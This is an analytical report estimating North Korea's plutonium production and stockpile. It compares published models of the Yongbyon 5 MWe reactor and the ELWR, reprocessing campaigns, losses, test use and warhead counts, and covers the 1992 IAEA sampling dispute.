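Albright applied this calculation to the 1994 fuel, about 48 tonnes. Burnups of 400 to 800 MWd/t gave 17 to 33 kilograms of plutonium, with a middle value of 25. He then checked whether the reactor could have run long enough. Reaching 800 MWd/t would have taken about 1,600 days at 25 MWt, or 55 percent of the time since 1986. If North Korea had replaced the whole core during the 1989 shutdown, the reactor would have had to run at that power for 85 percent of the time since the shutdown, which Albright did not find credible.

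The reactor could hardly reach a burnup of 600 to 700 MWd/t in two or three years, so that range may not be typical. VERTIC cites Braun and colleagues for it, but in their account of the visits, Yongbyon's director, Ri Hong Sop, mentions the range when discussing storage. He said used fuel with that burnup could sit in water for up to five years before its cladding began to corrode. The range fits the first load, which may have stayed in the reactor for eight years, much better than the later ones.

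*Reconstructing North Korea’s Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025) lists burnup ranges for each fuel load up to 2018. In one of its two histories, the first load stayed in the reactor until 1994. The table below compares two core models with estimates based on the midpoints of the burnup ranges, a 50-tonne core and a yield of 0.9 grams. All plutonium figures are in kilograms.

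| Cycle | Midpoint burnup (MWd/t) | Formula | de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt | Park and Hong (2019), MCNP6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1994 | 650 | 29.3 | 27.6 ± 1.8 | 18.5–26.9 |
| 2003–2005 | 280 | 12.6 | 12.8 ± 2.2 | 9.5–13.2 |
| 2005–2007 | 265 | 11.9 | 12.1 ± 2.0 | About 7.7 |
| 2013–2015 | 265 | 11.9 | 12.1 ± 2.0 | 5.3–7.7 |
| 2016–2018 | 275 | 12.4 | 12.8 ± 2.2 | Not estimated |
| Published or calculated total | | 78.1 | 77.0 ± 9.9 | |

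This multiplication gives a total within about a kilogram of the one that de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt got by simulating the neutrons. Jung and colleagues took their burnups from that same study, so the agreement shows that 0.9 is a fair average yield but provides no new evidence about how much heat the reactor produced.

### Why the core models disagree

Park and Hong's *An estimation of weapon-grade plutonium production from 5 MWe YongByon reactor* (2020) extended their earlier work. VERTIC reports the paper's estimate as 46.7 to 76.6 kilograms of plutonium by the end of the reactor's last run before 2021. The top of that range is close to de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's central figure.

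Park and Hong modeled the core in more detail than de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, who simulated a single fuel channel repeated endlessly in every direction and call for a full-core analysis. This difference in method has a moderate effect. If the burnups in the table are correct, Park and Hong's yields would give about 73 kilograms of plutonium with MCNP6 and 85 with ORIGEN-S.

Assumptions about how the reactor ran have a larger effect. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt applied their low and high average powers, 14 and 20 MWt, to every cycle since 2003. In the 2019 version of their study, Park and Hong started from estimates by Hecker and two colleagues of how much plutonium North Korea had separated, worked backward to a burnup, and fed that into their programs. For the 2013 to 2015 cycle, Hecker's group had estimated only 5.5 to 8 kilograms. Braun and colleagues, writing near the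 end of that cycle, thought the core held less than six kilograms because the reactor had run intermittently. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's estimate for that cycle is twice as high.

Park and Hong's method may make their figures slightly too low. Some plutonium is lost in reprocessing, so a burnup calculated from the separated plutonium will be lower than the true one. More importantly, their model takes its burnups from Hecker's estimates, so it can test the yield but cannot independently check those estimates.

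### What the error band leaves out

The ± 9.9 kilograms may look like a statistical margin of error, but for the cycles since 2003 it comes from running the model twice, with the low and the high power assumption. Several other doubts are outside it:

- **Idle months.** If the reactor was idle or nearly so for the 22 months in 2015 and 2016 that 38 North's analysts questioned, the total drops by about 10 kilograms. That alone would take the central estimate to the bottom of the band.
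- **The 1989 shutdown.** If North Korea replaced the whole core then, Jung and colleagues' burnups for that history add about six kilograms.
- **The first load's burnup.** De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's text gives 500 to 700 MWd/t, but their 27.6 ± 1.8 kilograms fits 600 to 700, the range Jung and colleagues use. Starting from 500 would lower the bottom of the band by four or five kilograms.
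- **The neutron calculation.** The choice of program moves the total by several kilograms in either direction. Jung, Kim and Kim (2021), who built another model of the core at Seoul National University, also point to missing design information, including how the operators rearrange fuel rods.

Albright's plutonium estimate for the first load has an uncertainty of about 30 percent, while de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's has an uncertainty of under 7 percent. The newer estimate has a smaller uncertainty because its model uses a narrower range of burnups, not because it is based on new measurements.

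The model's results stop in 2018, but the same power assumptions can be applied to later cycles. On those assumptions, the reactor would have produced 14 to 20 kilograms of plutonium in the 37 months to August 2024, and another 8 to 12 in the current cycle by August 2026. That would bring production since 1986 to roughly 90 to 120 kilograms.

Burkhard and Bridges give a much lower figure, four to six kilograms, for the 2025 reprocessing campaign, which presumably handled fuel from the 37-month cycle. To make so little plutonium in that time, the reactor would have had to average only 4 to 6 MWt (about a quarter of full power or less), or a little more if reprocessing losses were large. North Korea may also have reprocessed only part of the fuel. Burkhard and Bridges mention the reactor's age but do not show a calculation. Their estimate is close to what other analysts expect from one year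 of operation.

### The Experimental Light Water Reactor

The ELWR has four times the thermal power of the 5 MWe reactor, but it would make less than four times as much plutonium because its fuel is more enriched. North Korean officials said that the ELWR's four-tonne core would average 3.5 percent uranium-235, about five times the natural share. Neutrons in such fuel are more likely to hit a uranium-235 atom and cause a fission, so uranium-238 absorbs fewer neutrons for each unit of heat.

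In *Preliminary Estimates of Nuclear Weapon Potential in North Korea's New ELWR*, Lee, Kim and Hong (2024) assumed that the ELWR was a Russian VVER-type reactor and calculated a plutonium yield of 0.512 grams per megawatt-day, compared with 0.876 for the 5 MWe reactor. They estimated that the ELWR could supply 11.8 to 13.5 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, after deducting 10 percent for losses.

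The plutonium in the ELWR's fuel also becomes less suitable for weapons far sooner, because the reactor produces about 28 megawatts of heat per tonne of uranium, compared with half a megawatt in the 5 MWe reactor. In Lee and colleagues' calculation, the share of plutonium-239 fell to 93 percent after 116 days at full power in the ELWR and after 1,390 days in the 5 MWe reactor.

*Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production* (Park and Glaser, 2024) models the whole core, using the fuel layout of a standard Western power reactor. It compares three ways of running the reactor. The first gets as much heat as possible from each load of fuel, as an electricity company would. The second adds lithium to make tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosive power of a fission weapon. The third also makes tritium, but ends the run while the plutonium is still at least 90 percent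 plutonium-239. Since nobody outside North Korea knows what the fuel's cladding is made of, Park and Glaser ran each case with a zirconium alloy and with stainless steel, which absorbs more neutrons.

| Purpose | Cladding | Days at full power per load | Plutonium (kg a year) | Plutonium-239 | Tritium (g a year) | Enrichment needed (SWU a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Zirconium alloy | 804 | 11.8 | 69% | None | 7,110 |
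| Electricity | Steel | 526 | 13.6 | 77% | None | 10,671 |
| Tritium | Zirconium alloy | 393 | 14.7 | 82% | 82 | 14,017 |
| Tritium | Steel | 291 | 15.1 | 86% | 48 | 18,457 |
| Both | Zirconium alloy | 198 | 15.6 | 90% | 116 | 26,060 |
| Both | Steel | 202 | 15.5 | 90% | 56 | 25,627 |

The quantity of plutonium varies little across the table, from about 12 to 16 kilograms a year, but the plutonium's quality and the amount of enriched uranium the reactor needs vary a great deal.

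Park and Glaser consider tritium the reactor's most attractive contribution to a weapons program. Tritium decays by about 5.5 percent a year, so boosted warheads need regular refills. If each warhead holds 10 grams, the 48 to 82 grams a year from a tritium core would replace the losses in 88 to 150 warheads. If North Korea put half of the tritium into new weapons, it could add two to four boosted warheads a year.

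Making weapons-grade plutonium would take more enrichment. Running the zirconium-clad core for both materials takes about 19,000 SWU a year more than running it for electricity. At the rate Lewis and Lair use in their calculation for Kangson, that much enrichment could make about 88 kilograms of HEU. By Hecker's working figures, this is enough for three bombs, the same number the 15.6 kilograms of plutonium would supply. Park and Glaser estimate that the ELWR would need only about 5,400 SWU a year if North Korea can reprocess its ceramic fuel and reuse the uranium, which is still about 3 percent uranium-235.

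### Where 20 kilograms a year comes from

The highest published estimate for the ELWR, up to 20 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, comes from *Modeling Plutonium Production in the Experimental Light Water Reactor of North Korea* (Gustavsson, Andersson and colleagues, 2025). It assumes fuel with no more than 1.75 percent uranium-235, half the level North Korean officials described. With less uranium-235 in the fuel, uranium-238 absorbs more of the neutrons. Open Nuclear Network, where one of the co-authors works, says in a summary that producing 20 kilograms would require very rapid core exchanges. Because the reactor's observed stops have lasted several weeks, the organization considers up to 15 kilograms more realistic.

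Albright also arrived at 20 kilograms, but he assumed a design in which enriched "driver" fuel sends neutrons into separate uranium targets, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk. Lee and colleagues report that Albright's institute assumes a yield of 0.85 grams per megawatt-day for the ELWR. The reactor would make 20 kilograms at that yield with a capacity factor of about 64 percent, but it could not make that much at Lee and colleagues' yield of 0.512 grams, even with a capacity factor of 100 percent.

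Hecker's published figures vary too. Arms Control Wonk quotes him as saying the reactor could make 10 to 15 kilograms a year on shortened cycles, well above the roughly six he suggested in 2021.

### What refueling would reveal

Satellites can show how often the reactor stops, though not what is in the fuel. Park and Glaser assume that each refueling takes 30 days. On that assumption, a core run at full power for weapons-grade plutonium would need new fuel about every seven and a half months, and a core run for electricity every 18 to 27 months. Repeated stops of several weeks, at intervals well under a year, would be a strong sign of weapons use, particularly if trucks or containers then moved used fuel toward the Radiochemical Laboratory.

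The ELWR's first run does not fit either pattern well. It began in October 2023 and lasted, with short interruptions, until early August 2025. Burkhard and Bridges then saw no water discharge until 13 November and no steady discharge until 24 November. They suggest North Korea may have replaced the fuel during this break. Daily NK's *Satellite imagery shows Yongbyon nuclear complex in active modernization phase*, which draws on images up to March 2026, still describes the reactor as in a testing or early operational phase.

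The plutonium could be weapons-grade if the reactor ran at low power, even though a run of nearly two years suggests electricity production. Park and Glaser's limit of about 200 days applies at full power. The IAEA estimated that the reactor was on for 70 percent of the last year of the run. If that share held for the whole run, the reactor operated for about 465 days. If its power averaged 43 MWt or less over those days, the fuel would have stayed within the limit and would contain at most about 10 kilograms of plutonium. Burkhard and Bridges doubt that the reactor reached full power and suggest that it made several kilograms.

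Refueling is also a poor guide if North Korea uses targets. Operators could replace the targets without changing the fuel, and Burkhard and Bridges point out that this would not require an extended shutdown. In overhead imagery, a reactor making weapons-grade plutonium this way could appear to have the same long cycles as a power station.

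## From used fuel to a plutonium stockpile

The plutonium in used fuel is far too dilute for a bomb. A load from the 5 MWe reactor typically holds about 12 kilograms of it in 50 tonnes of uranium, or about a quarter of a gram per kilogram. The five kilograms that Hecker assumes for one bomb are spread through more than 20 tonnes of uranium, along with waste so radioactive that workers have to stay behind heavy shielding.

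The rods first spend about three months under water while the most intense radioactivity dies down, according to Sulgiye Park in *Status on North Korea's Fissile Material Production*. Workers at the Radiochemical Laboratory then strip and dissolve the rods, extract the uranium and plutonium with a solvent, and separate the two. VERTIC cites estimates that the laboratory can process 110 to 250 tonnes of uranium a year, so a full load of rods should take two to six months.

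Until then, the plutonium counts as production but not as separated stock. The stock therefore excludes the plutonium in the reactor's current fuel, which may have reached 8 to 12 kilograms by August 2026.

### Signs of a reprocessing campaign

The laboratory gets its steam from a coal-fired plant to the south, and analysts watch the plant's smokestack for signs of a campaign. Because smoke can come and go between satellite passes, they also watch a nearby pond where coal ash collects until workers clear it out.

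Brief emissions from the steam plant are not enough to show that a reprocessing campaign is under way. 38 North saw emissions on 3 December 2024, a few months after the plant was renovated, but found no sign of a campaign because the plant had not gone into extended operation. By March 2025 the evidence was stronger. The Korea Herald reported the IAEA's finding that the steam plant was running and that the reactor had earlier stopped for about 60 days, long enough to refuel. The laboratory therefore had steam and a new load of used fuel. A year later Grossi said that the laboratory had reprocessed fuel between January and September 2025, according to Financial News' *North Korea secretly extracted plutonium to advance its nuclear program* (2026).

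Observers cannot tell from steam what the laboratory is doing with the fuel. Burkhard and Bridges explain that operators need steam early in a campaign, to drive off volatile fission products, and again afterward, to reduce and solidify the waste. Smoke can therefore continue after separation has ended, or appear in a year with no separation.

CSIS Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Indicates Activity at Yongbyon Nuclear Reprocessing Facilities* (2021) compared Landsat images from March and April 2021 with one from January. The January image showed only warming from the sun, while the later ones showed concentrated heat over the steam plant and the laboratory's main processing halls. CSIS concluded that a reprocessing campaign was probably under way or about to start. Hecker told 38 North that the activity could equally be treatment of waste from an earlier campaign, and that nobody knew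 which it was.

The location of the heat slightly favored separation over waste treatment, because waste treatment has its own buildings at the laboratory, according to Shin, Bergner and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear Safety Under Strain*. But Landsat's coarse pixels can blur neighboring buildings together. The fuel supply was also inconclusive, because fuel from the reactor's last run, which ended in 2018, might not yet have been reprocessed. The IAEA eventually counted 2021 as a full campaign.

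The steam plant's operation in 2023 was easier to interpret. It ran intermittently from late June to late August, which the IAEA found consistent with waste treatment or maintenance. The reactor was in the middle of a cycle and had discharged no new load of fuel since the 2021 campaign.

Trucks at the building that receives used fuel are another sign of reprocessing, but also an unreliable one. Burkhard and Bridges saw a truck or container there on 24 November 2025 and another truck in the open doorway on 8 December, more than two months after the IAEA's last signs of reprocessing. In April 2026 Grossi reported a rise in operations at the reprocessing unit, according to Euronews (2026). The 5 MWe reactor's current fuel was still in its core throughout, so the laboratory may have been treating waste, finishing an older load or receiving fuel from the ELWR. Shin and colleagues found no public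 information on whether any fuel has left the ELWR.

### The known campaigns

The table's kilogram figures for 2003 to 2016 come from Hecker, Braun and Lawrence's *North Korea's Stockpiles of Fissile Material* (2016), as Lee and colleagues reproduce them. For 2021 and 2025, the match between campaigns and fuel loads is an inference.

| Campaign | Fuel | Plutonium separated (kg) | Basis for the campaign |
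|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2003 | Unloaded in 1994 | 20–30 | North Korean announcement |
| June to December 2005 | 2003–2005 cycle | 10–14 | North Korean announcement |
| 2009 | 2005–2007 cycle | About 8 | North Korean announcement |
| 2016 | 2013–2015 cycle | 5.5–8 | IAEA inference, which North Korea confirmed |
| 2018 | Unknown | No estimate | A shorter campaign in VERTIC's list, credited to the IAEA |
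| 2021 | Probably the 2016–2018 cycle | No estimate | IAEA inference |
| Late January to September 2025 | Probably the 2021–2024 cycle | 4–6, or 16 | IAEA inference |

Hecker and his colleagues estimated 45 to 62 kilograms of plutonium by 2016, including up to two kilograms from before 1992. The confirmation that year, which SIPRI records, is the best evidence that the outside signs work, though it is only one case.

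### Losses

VERTIC deducts 15 percent for reprocessing losses, and Lee and colleagues deduct 10 percent. Most of VERTIC's 15 percent is lost when workers strip the cladding, because the later chemical steps are usually very efficient.

The 2003 campaign probably lost more. Its fuel had been in the reactor's storage pond since 1994, and the magnesium-alloy cladding corrodes in water. Shin and colleagues report that poor water chemistry at Yongbyon seriously damaged stored fuel and left contaminated sludge. VERTIC privately consulted a specialist, who expected very high losses from that load. Later loads went to the laboratory sooner and should have lost less, but VERTIC uses the same rate for all of them.

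That simplification may not distort the total much. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's central estimate is 77 kilograms of plutonium produced by 2018. If every load lost 15 percent, 65 kilograms would remain. If the corroded load lost 30 percent and the others 5 percent, 66 kilograms would remain.

### Plutonium used in nuclear tests

Sulgiye Park estimates that North Korea's six nuclear tests used 19 ± 3 kilograms of plutonium, or a little over three kilograms each on average. The estimate depends on the type of device used in each test, which outsiders have to infer largely from the size of the explosion and North Korea's own claims.

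| Test | Yield (kilotons) | Type of device Park assumes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 0.5–2 | Implosion |
| May 2009 | 2–5 | Implosion |
| February 2013 | 6–15 | Composite core, combining plutonium and HEU |
| January 2016 | 7–15 | Thermonuclear |
| September 2016 | 10–25 | Thermonuclear |
| September 2017 | More than 100 | Thermonuclear |

A thermonuclear weapon uses a fission device to ignite fusion fuel, and Hecker thinks the one tested in 2017 probably had plutonium in its fission device. The assumptions are less certain for the two tests in 2016, because an ordinary fission bomb could have produced the yield of either one. Any device that contained only HEU would have used no plutonium.

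In June 2008, North Korea declared that it had separated 30.8 kilograms of plutonium and used two kilograms in the 2006 test, according to a diplomatic source cited in Global Security Newswire's *North Korea Declares 31 Kilograms of Plutonium*. The Institute for Science and International Security had assumed five kilograms for the same device. Albright, the institute's head, called the two-kilogram claim the most puzzling part of the declaration. He said that such a small device would be very hard, but not impossible, to make and would have a low yield. The explosion was small. The two figures for this one test differ by three kilograms, as much as Park's margin of error for all six tests.

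Hecker and his colleagues seem to have deducted more plutonium per test than Park did. They put the inventory at 20 to 40 kilograms in 2016, which is 22 to 25 kilograms less than their total for separated plutonium. That difference would be consistent with deducting about five kilograms for each of the five tests North Korea had carried out by then.

### Comparing the published stocks

South Korean government figures for North Korea's plutonium are higher than most. DW's *N. Korea has plutonium for 10 nukes, says South* (2017) reports that the Defense Ministry put the stock at 50 kilograms, up from 40 eight years earlier. The ministry's 2022 white paper raised the figure to about 70, according to Yang's *Why Is North Korea's Nuclear Warhead Count Only Estimated?*. South Korea's intelligence service also gave about 70 in September 2024, according to ABC News' *N. Korea has enough uranium to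 build a number of bombs*. The Arms Control Association in Washington gives 60 to 80. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) listed separated plutonium and plutonium still in used fuel separately, which few others do.

| Source | Date of estimate | Plutonium (kg) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Science and International Security | End of 2014 | 30–34 | Separated, with another 2–4 in used fuel |
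| South Korean Defense Ministry | January 2017 | 50 | Holdings |
| Hecker | 2021 | 25–48 | Inventory after losses and tests |
| South Korean Defense Ministry | 2022 | About 70 | Holdings |
| Sulgiye Park | October 2023 | 44–63 | Production minus tests, with no deduction for losses |
| International Panel on Fissile Materials | 2024 | About 40 | Separated |
| South Korean intelligence service | September 2024 | About 70 | Holdings |
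| Arms Control Association | About 2024 | 60–80 | Holdings |
| South Korean unification minister | March 2026 | About 100 | Total extracted over 30 years |

Much of the gap between Hecker and Park arises because Park estimates total production, while Hecker estimates the inventory left after losses and tests. Subtracting 15 percent for losses from Park's 63 to 82 kilograms leaves 54 to 70 kilograms before tests. Adding the 30 kilograms for six tests back to Hecker's 25 to 48 kilograms gives a similar 55 to 78. The two therefore roughly agree on how much plutonium North Korea has separated, and differ mainly on how much it has used in tests. VERTIC obscures this by listing Hecker's range as an estimate of total production.

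The South Korean series is harder to explain. Seoul's estimate rose from 50 kilograms in January 2017 to 70 in the 2022 white paper, but North Korea had only one new load to reprocess in that time. In De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's model, that load contained about 13 kilograms of plutonium before losses. Seoul may have revised its view of earlier campaigns or counted plutonium that was still in the reactor.

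Only the minister's total includes the 2025 campaign. Adding the plutonium from that campaign to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' estimate of 40 kilograms gives 44 to 46 kilograms if Burkhard and Bridges are right about the yield. If the laboratory processed the whole load and the reactor had run as most models assume, the stock would be 52 to 57 kilograms.

### Did North Korea extract 16 kilograms in a year?

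South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said in March 2026 that North Korea might have extracted around 100 kilograms of plutonium over 30 years, including 16 kilograms in the previous year. He added that this would be enough for some 20 weapons (quoted in CSIS Beyond Parallel, *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete*, 2026).

Chung also referred to an IAEA report while speaking to lawmakers, according to Kim (2026), in *Government*. The 16-kilogram figure probably did not come from the agency, since Grossi had described the campaign four days earlier without giving a quantity. It may come from South Korean intelligence. In the same session, Chung wrongly said that Grossi had mentioned an enrichment plant at Kusong, an error Moon (2026) concedes in *Don't shoot the messenger*, a column that otherwise defends the minister.

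The 5 MWe reactor could not have made 16 kilograms of plutonium in one year, because even running continuously at 25 MWt it would have made only about eight. The ELWR is an unlikely source of the rest. It ran until early August 2025, and its fuel would have needed several months to cool before reprocessing, but the last signs of reprocessing date from September.

The figure makes more sense as three years' output that North Korea separated in a single campaign. The fuel had probably been in the reactor for the 37 months to August 2024. Lee and colleagues estimate that the reactor can supply 5.0 to 5.8 kilograms of separated plutonium a year, or 16 to 18 kilograms over that period. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's lower and higher assumptions about the reactor's power give 12 to 17 kilograms after losses of 15 percent. The campaign lasted about eight months, which was long enough for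 the laboratory to process the whole load.

Reaching 16 kilograms would still have required the old reactor to perform well. With 15 percent losses, it would have had to average nearly 19 MWt over the whole cycle, including shutdowns. In the year to August 2024 it ran for perhaps 78 to 87 percent of the time. If that was typical, it would have had to run at 21 to 24 MWt, close to its maximum.

Burkhard and Bridges' estimate of four to six kilograms is about a third as much, and would imply that the reactor ran at very low power or that the laboratory processed only part of the load. The trucks at the receipt building in November and December could have been bringing the rest, but no image shows what they carried. Without such evidence, 12 to 17 kilograms is the more natural estimate for a full load, and Chung's figure is near the top of that range. Treating 16 kilograms as an annual rate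 would overstate the stockpile's growth about threefold.

Chung's total of 100 kilograms is harder to support. After 15 percent losses, de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's range for fuel up to 2018 is 57 to 74 kilograms, and the 2025 campaign adds 12 to 17, so North Korea could have extracted 69 to 91 kilograms. Chung's total is above that range but within the 81 to 107 kilograms of plutonium that formed in all this fuel. It does roughly agree with Seoul's earlier figures, since subtracting the 16 kilograms and Park's 19 for tests leaves 65, close to the 70 that the intelligence service reported in 2024.

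### From kilograms to warheads

Chung's 20 weapons correspond to five kilograms of plutonium each, with nothing deducted for tests. Subtracting the 19 kilograms that Park thinks the tests used would leave enough for 16.

The amount of plutonium needed per weapon is also uncertain. Wolfsthal (2005), in *Estimates of North Korea's Possible Nuclear Stockpile*, calculated how many weapons 43 to 57 kilograms would make using three different amounts per weapon. At four kilograms, which the US Department of Energy has said can be enough, the upper end of the stock would make 14 weapons. At five kilograms the range was 8 to 11, and at the IAEA's figure of eight kilograms it was 5 to 7. Analysts still disagree about the amount. Lee and colleagues use three to four kilograms, while a 2016 estimate in the Wisconsin Project's *Pyongyang's Growing Nuclear Arsenal* uses eight.

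The table applies different assumptions to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' 40 kilograms and to the lowest and highest figures from Hecker and Park, counting only complete weapons.

| Plutonium stock | 4 kg each | 5 kg each | 6 kg each | 8 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 kg | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40 kg | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 63 kg | 15 | 12 | 10 | 7 |

The largest stock is two and a half times the smallest, but the highest warhead count is five times the lowest. Published ranges can understate this spread. Park assumes four to six kilograms per weapon and gives 9 to 12 weapons, with a margin of two. Combining Park's smallest stock with the largest core, and the largest stock with the smallest core, would give 7 to 15.

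Some plutonium may also remain outside the weapons. *North Korea's Nuclear Capabilities*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, assumed in 2017 that only 70 percent of the plutonium was in weapons. On that assumption, 40 kilograms would supply five bombs of five kilograms each instead of eight.

The choice of design matters even more once HEU is counted. Albright estimated North Korea's arsenal at the end of 2023 for three cases. If all the weapons were simple fission bombs, it could have had 77, by the median estimate. If all had composite cores, it could have had only 20, because each would need some of the scarce plutonium. A mix that included thermonuclear weapons gave 53. Averaging the three cases produced a median of 50 and a range of 38 to 68, which understates how much the total depends on the design.

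Recent estimates of the whole arsenal differ widely. Grossi spoke of "a few dozen warheads" in April 2026, while the Federation of American Scientists estimated about 60 that March, according to Arms Control Today's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026). Lee Sang-kyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses put the number at 127 to 150, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*. Plutonium cannot account for a gap of that size, because even 63 kilograms, at four kilograms per bomb, would make only 15 bombs. Most of the weapons in the highest estimate would therefore have to use HEU.

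## Checking a declaration against physical samples

Estimates of North Korea's plutonium depend on assumptions about how the 5 MWe reactor ran. Inspectors with access to Yongbyon could test those assumptions, because making plutonium leaves traces in the waste, the equipment and the reactor. They have taken the necessary samples only once, in 1992, to check North Korea's first declaration.

### The 1992 discrepancy

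North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated 90 to 100 grams of plutonium in a single campaign in the spring of 1990. It said the plutonium came from a few damaged rods, which had held about 130 grams, and that the rest had gone into the waste or the equipment. Albright calculates that this would take about 70 rods, or 450 kilograms of uranium, less than one percent of the core. North Korean officials added that their scientists had separated a few grams in 1975 from the fuel of a Soviet-supplied research reactor.

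The inspectors sampled the separated plutonium, material left over from different steps in the process, and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe, and in the United States analyzed the samples. The analysis can detect a few femtograms (millionths of a billionth of a gram) of plutonium, so ordinary cleaning would not necessarily remove the evidence.

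The swipes could date the separation because one plutonium isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 13 years. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. The ratio of the two gives the age:

**years since separation = −(1 ÷ 0.053) × ln(plutonium-241 ÷ (plutonium-241 + americium-241))**

Americium makes up about 5 percent of the combined amount after one year, 10 percent after two and 15 percent after three. A single campaign in 1990 should have given one date, but the samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

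Two other results contradicted the declaration. Plutonium left in the waste should have the same mix of isotopes as plutonium separated from the same rods, but the share of plutonium-240 differed, so other fuel must have passed through the plant. The isotopes also showed a higher burnup than North Korea had claimed, which meant more plutonium in each tonne of fuel.

North Korea replied that waste from the 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for differences in burnup between rods. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove-box results. The operators had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents that might have skewed those results by removing more of one element than the other, so the IAEA also sampled nearby areas where nobody had used solvents. It found the same kind of inconsistency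 there. In *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, a critical account of American policy, Sigal still allows that more innocent work in the glove boxes could have contributed to the results.

The samples were strong evidence of undeclared separation, but they could not show how much plutonium was involved. A particle in a glove box has the same age and isotopes whether the campaign produced ten grams or ten kilograms. IAEA inspectors considered whether North Korea had reprocessed more fuel than it admitted from the research reactor, which would account for a few tens of grams of missing plutonium at most, or from the 5 MWe reactor, which could account for several kilograms.

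The waste could have settled the question, because the quantity of fission products in it depends on how much fuel the plant has dissolved. American satellite images showed two probable waste sites that North Korea had not declared. One was an outdoor store, apparently for waste from the research reactor. Workers had covered it with earth and landscaped it. The other was a building about 150 meters from the Radiochemical Laboratory. Workers had piled earth around its lower floor, and trenches between the two buildings suggested buried pipes. Inspectors visited the building in September 1992, before they knew about the images, and saw only one story. North Korea later refused to let them return to take samples, saying both sites were military. After the IAEA's board demanded access in February 1993, North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

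### How the 1989 shutdown became "one or two bombs"

Analysts based their estimates of the missing plutonium on a long shutdown of the reactor in 1989, when North Korea could have removed fuel. Defense Secretary Les Aspin revealed the shutdown in December 1993 and said it had lasted 100 days. A US official later told Albright that this was only a rough figure and that the shutdown had lasted closer to 70 days.

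The length of the shutdown matters because unloading thousands of rods takes time. Albright started from the British Calder Hall reactors, which had a similar design, and estimated that one machine would need about 65 days to empty the Yongbyon core. Refilling it would bring the total to 100 to 130 days. In 70 days, North Korea could have replaced between half and two-thirds of the fuel with one machine, or all of it with two. Nobody outside the country knew how many machines it had in 1989.

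The estimate of the fuel's plutonium content came from the IAEA's own samples. The plutonium in them was slightly more than 97.5 percent plutonium-239, which indicates a burnup of about 300 to 330 MWd/t. That corresponds to 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium per tonne of fuel. Albright multiplied this plutonium content by the amount of fuel North Korea might have removed and deducted 10 percent for losses.

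| Case | Fuel removed | Plutonium in the fuel | Plutonium separated | Operation needed from 1986 to 1989, as a share of full time at 25 MWt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's declaration | About 0.45 tonnes | 0.13 kg | 0.09 kg | Not a constraint |
| Half the core | 25 tonnes | 7 kg | 6 kg | 35–40% |
| The whole core | 50 tonnes | 14 kg | 13 kg | 55% |

The range of 6 to 13 kilograms is enough for one or two weapons, which matches what American officials had concluded. According to Sigal, North Korea's declaration prompted that conclusion. US intelligence had not known of any reprocessing, and North Korea's admission that it had separated 90 grams of plutonium led it to reconsider how much fuel the country might have removed. In 1993 the CIA's assessment that North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two weapons became public. In December Aspin spoke of enough for one bomb, or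 "a bomb and a half at the outside".

Albright warned that such figures might be too high, because no analyst wanted to underestimate the plutonium. He called his own calculation for 1989 a worst case. It assumes that North Korea unloaded as much fuel as it could during the shutdown and then reprocessed nearly all of it. The samples don't prove either assumption. His upper bound was more than a hundred times his lower bound, which was the 100 grams that North Korea had declared.

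Officials later dropped the qualification, turning an estimate of the plutonium North Korea could have separated into a statement about weapons it possessed. Nikitin (2013), in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, a report for the US Congress, quotes Secretary of State Colin Powell saying in December 2002 that North Korea had "a couple of nuclear weapons" and had had them for years. The plutonium for those weapons would have had to date from before the 1994 freeze.

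Later work also lowered the estimate for the whole core. For a full discharge in 1989, de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt use a burnup of 185 MWd/t from a book that Albright co-edited in 2000. At a yield of 0.9 grams per megawatt-day, the core would have held about 8 kilograms of plutonium instead of 14.

### The fuel unloaded in 1994

The next refueling gave the IAEA a chance to find out what had happened in 1989. If North Korea had removed only a few damaged rods, nearly all the fuel in the core would have been there since 1986. If it had replaced half the core or more, much of the fuel would have been there for only about five years.

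To tell the difference, inspectors wanted to choose a few hundred of the roughly 7,700 rods from known positions. They needed to know the positions because burnup is several times higher at the center of the core than at the edge, so a rod with moderate burnup might have spent eight years near the edge or five years closer to the center. North Korea had also told the IAEA that the control rods had been unevenly arranged in the early years, which reduced burnup on one side of the core.

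On 12 May 1994, North Korea told the IAEA that it had already begun unloading the reactor's fuel. It let inspectors watch but not select rods, and offered to let them sample the fuel once it was in the storage pond. The IAEA refused because nobody could then tell where in the core each rod had been. North Korea had said the work would take two months, but it used a new machine, worked around the clock and had removed almost half the fuel by 27 May. On 2 June, the IAEA announced that it could no longer select the rods it needed. Fischer, the agency's historian, writes that the disorderly unloading made it virtually impossible to reconstruct the core's history.

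Inspectors may also have lost an earlier chance to measure the fuel. Sigal reports that the IAEA asked for rods in November 1992, and that North Korea said its refueling machine was broken. By February 1993 the agency believed the fuel had become too old for the measurement it planned. According to an American official, nobody had analyzed whether that was true, and in July 1993 scientists at Los Alamos found that inspectors could still have learned everything they needed from the fuel. But the rods were then still in their original positions, so the finding does not show that inspectors could have recovered the history from rods in the pond.

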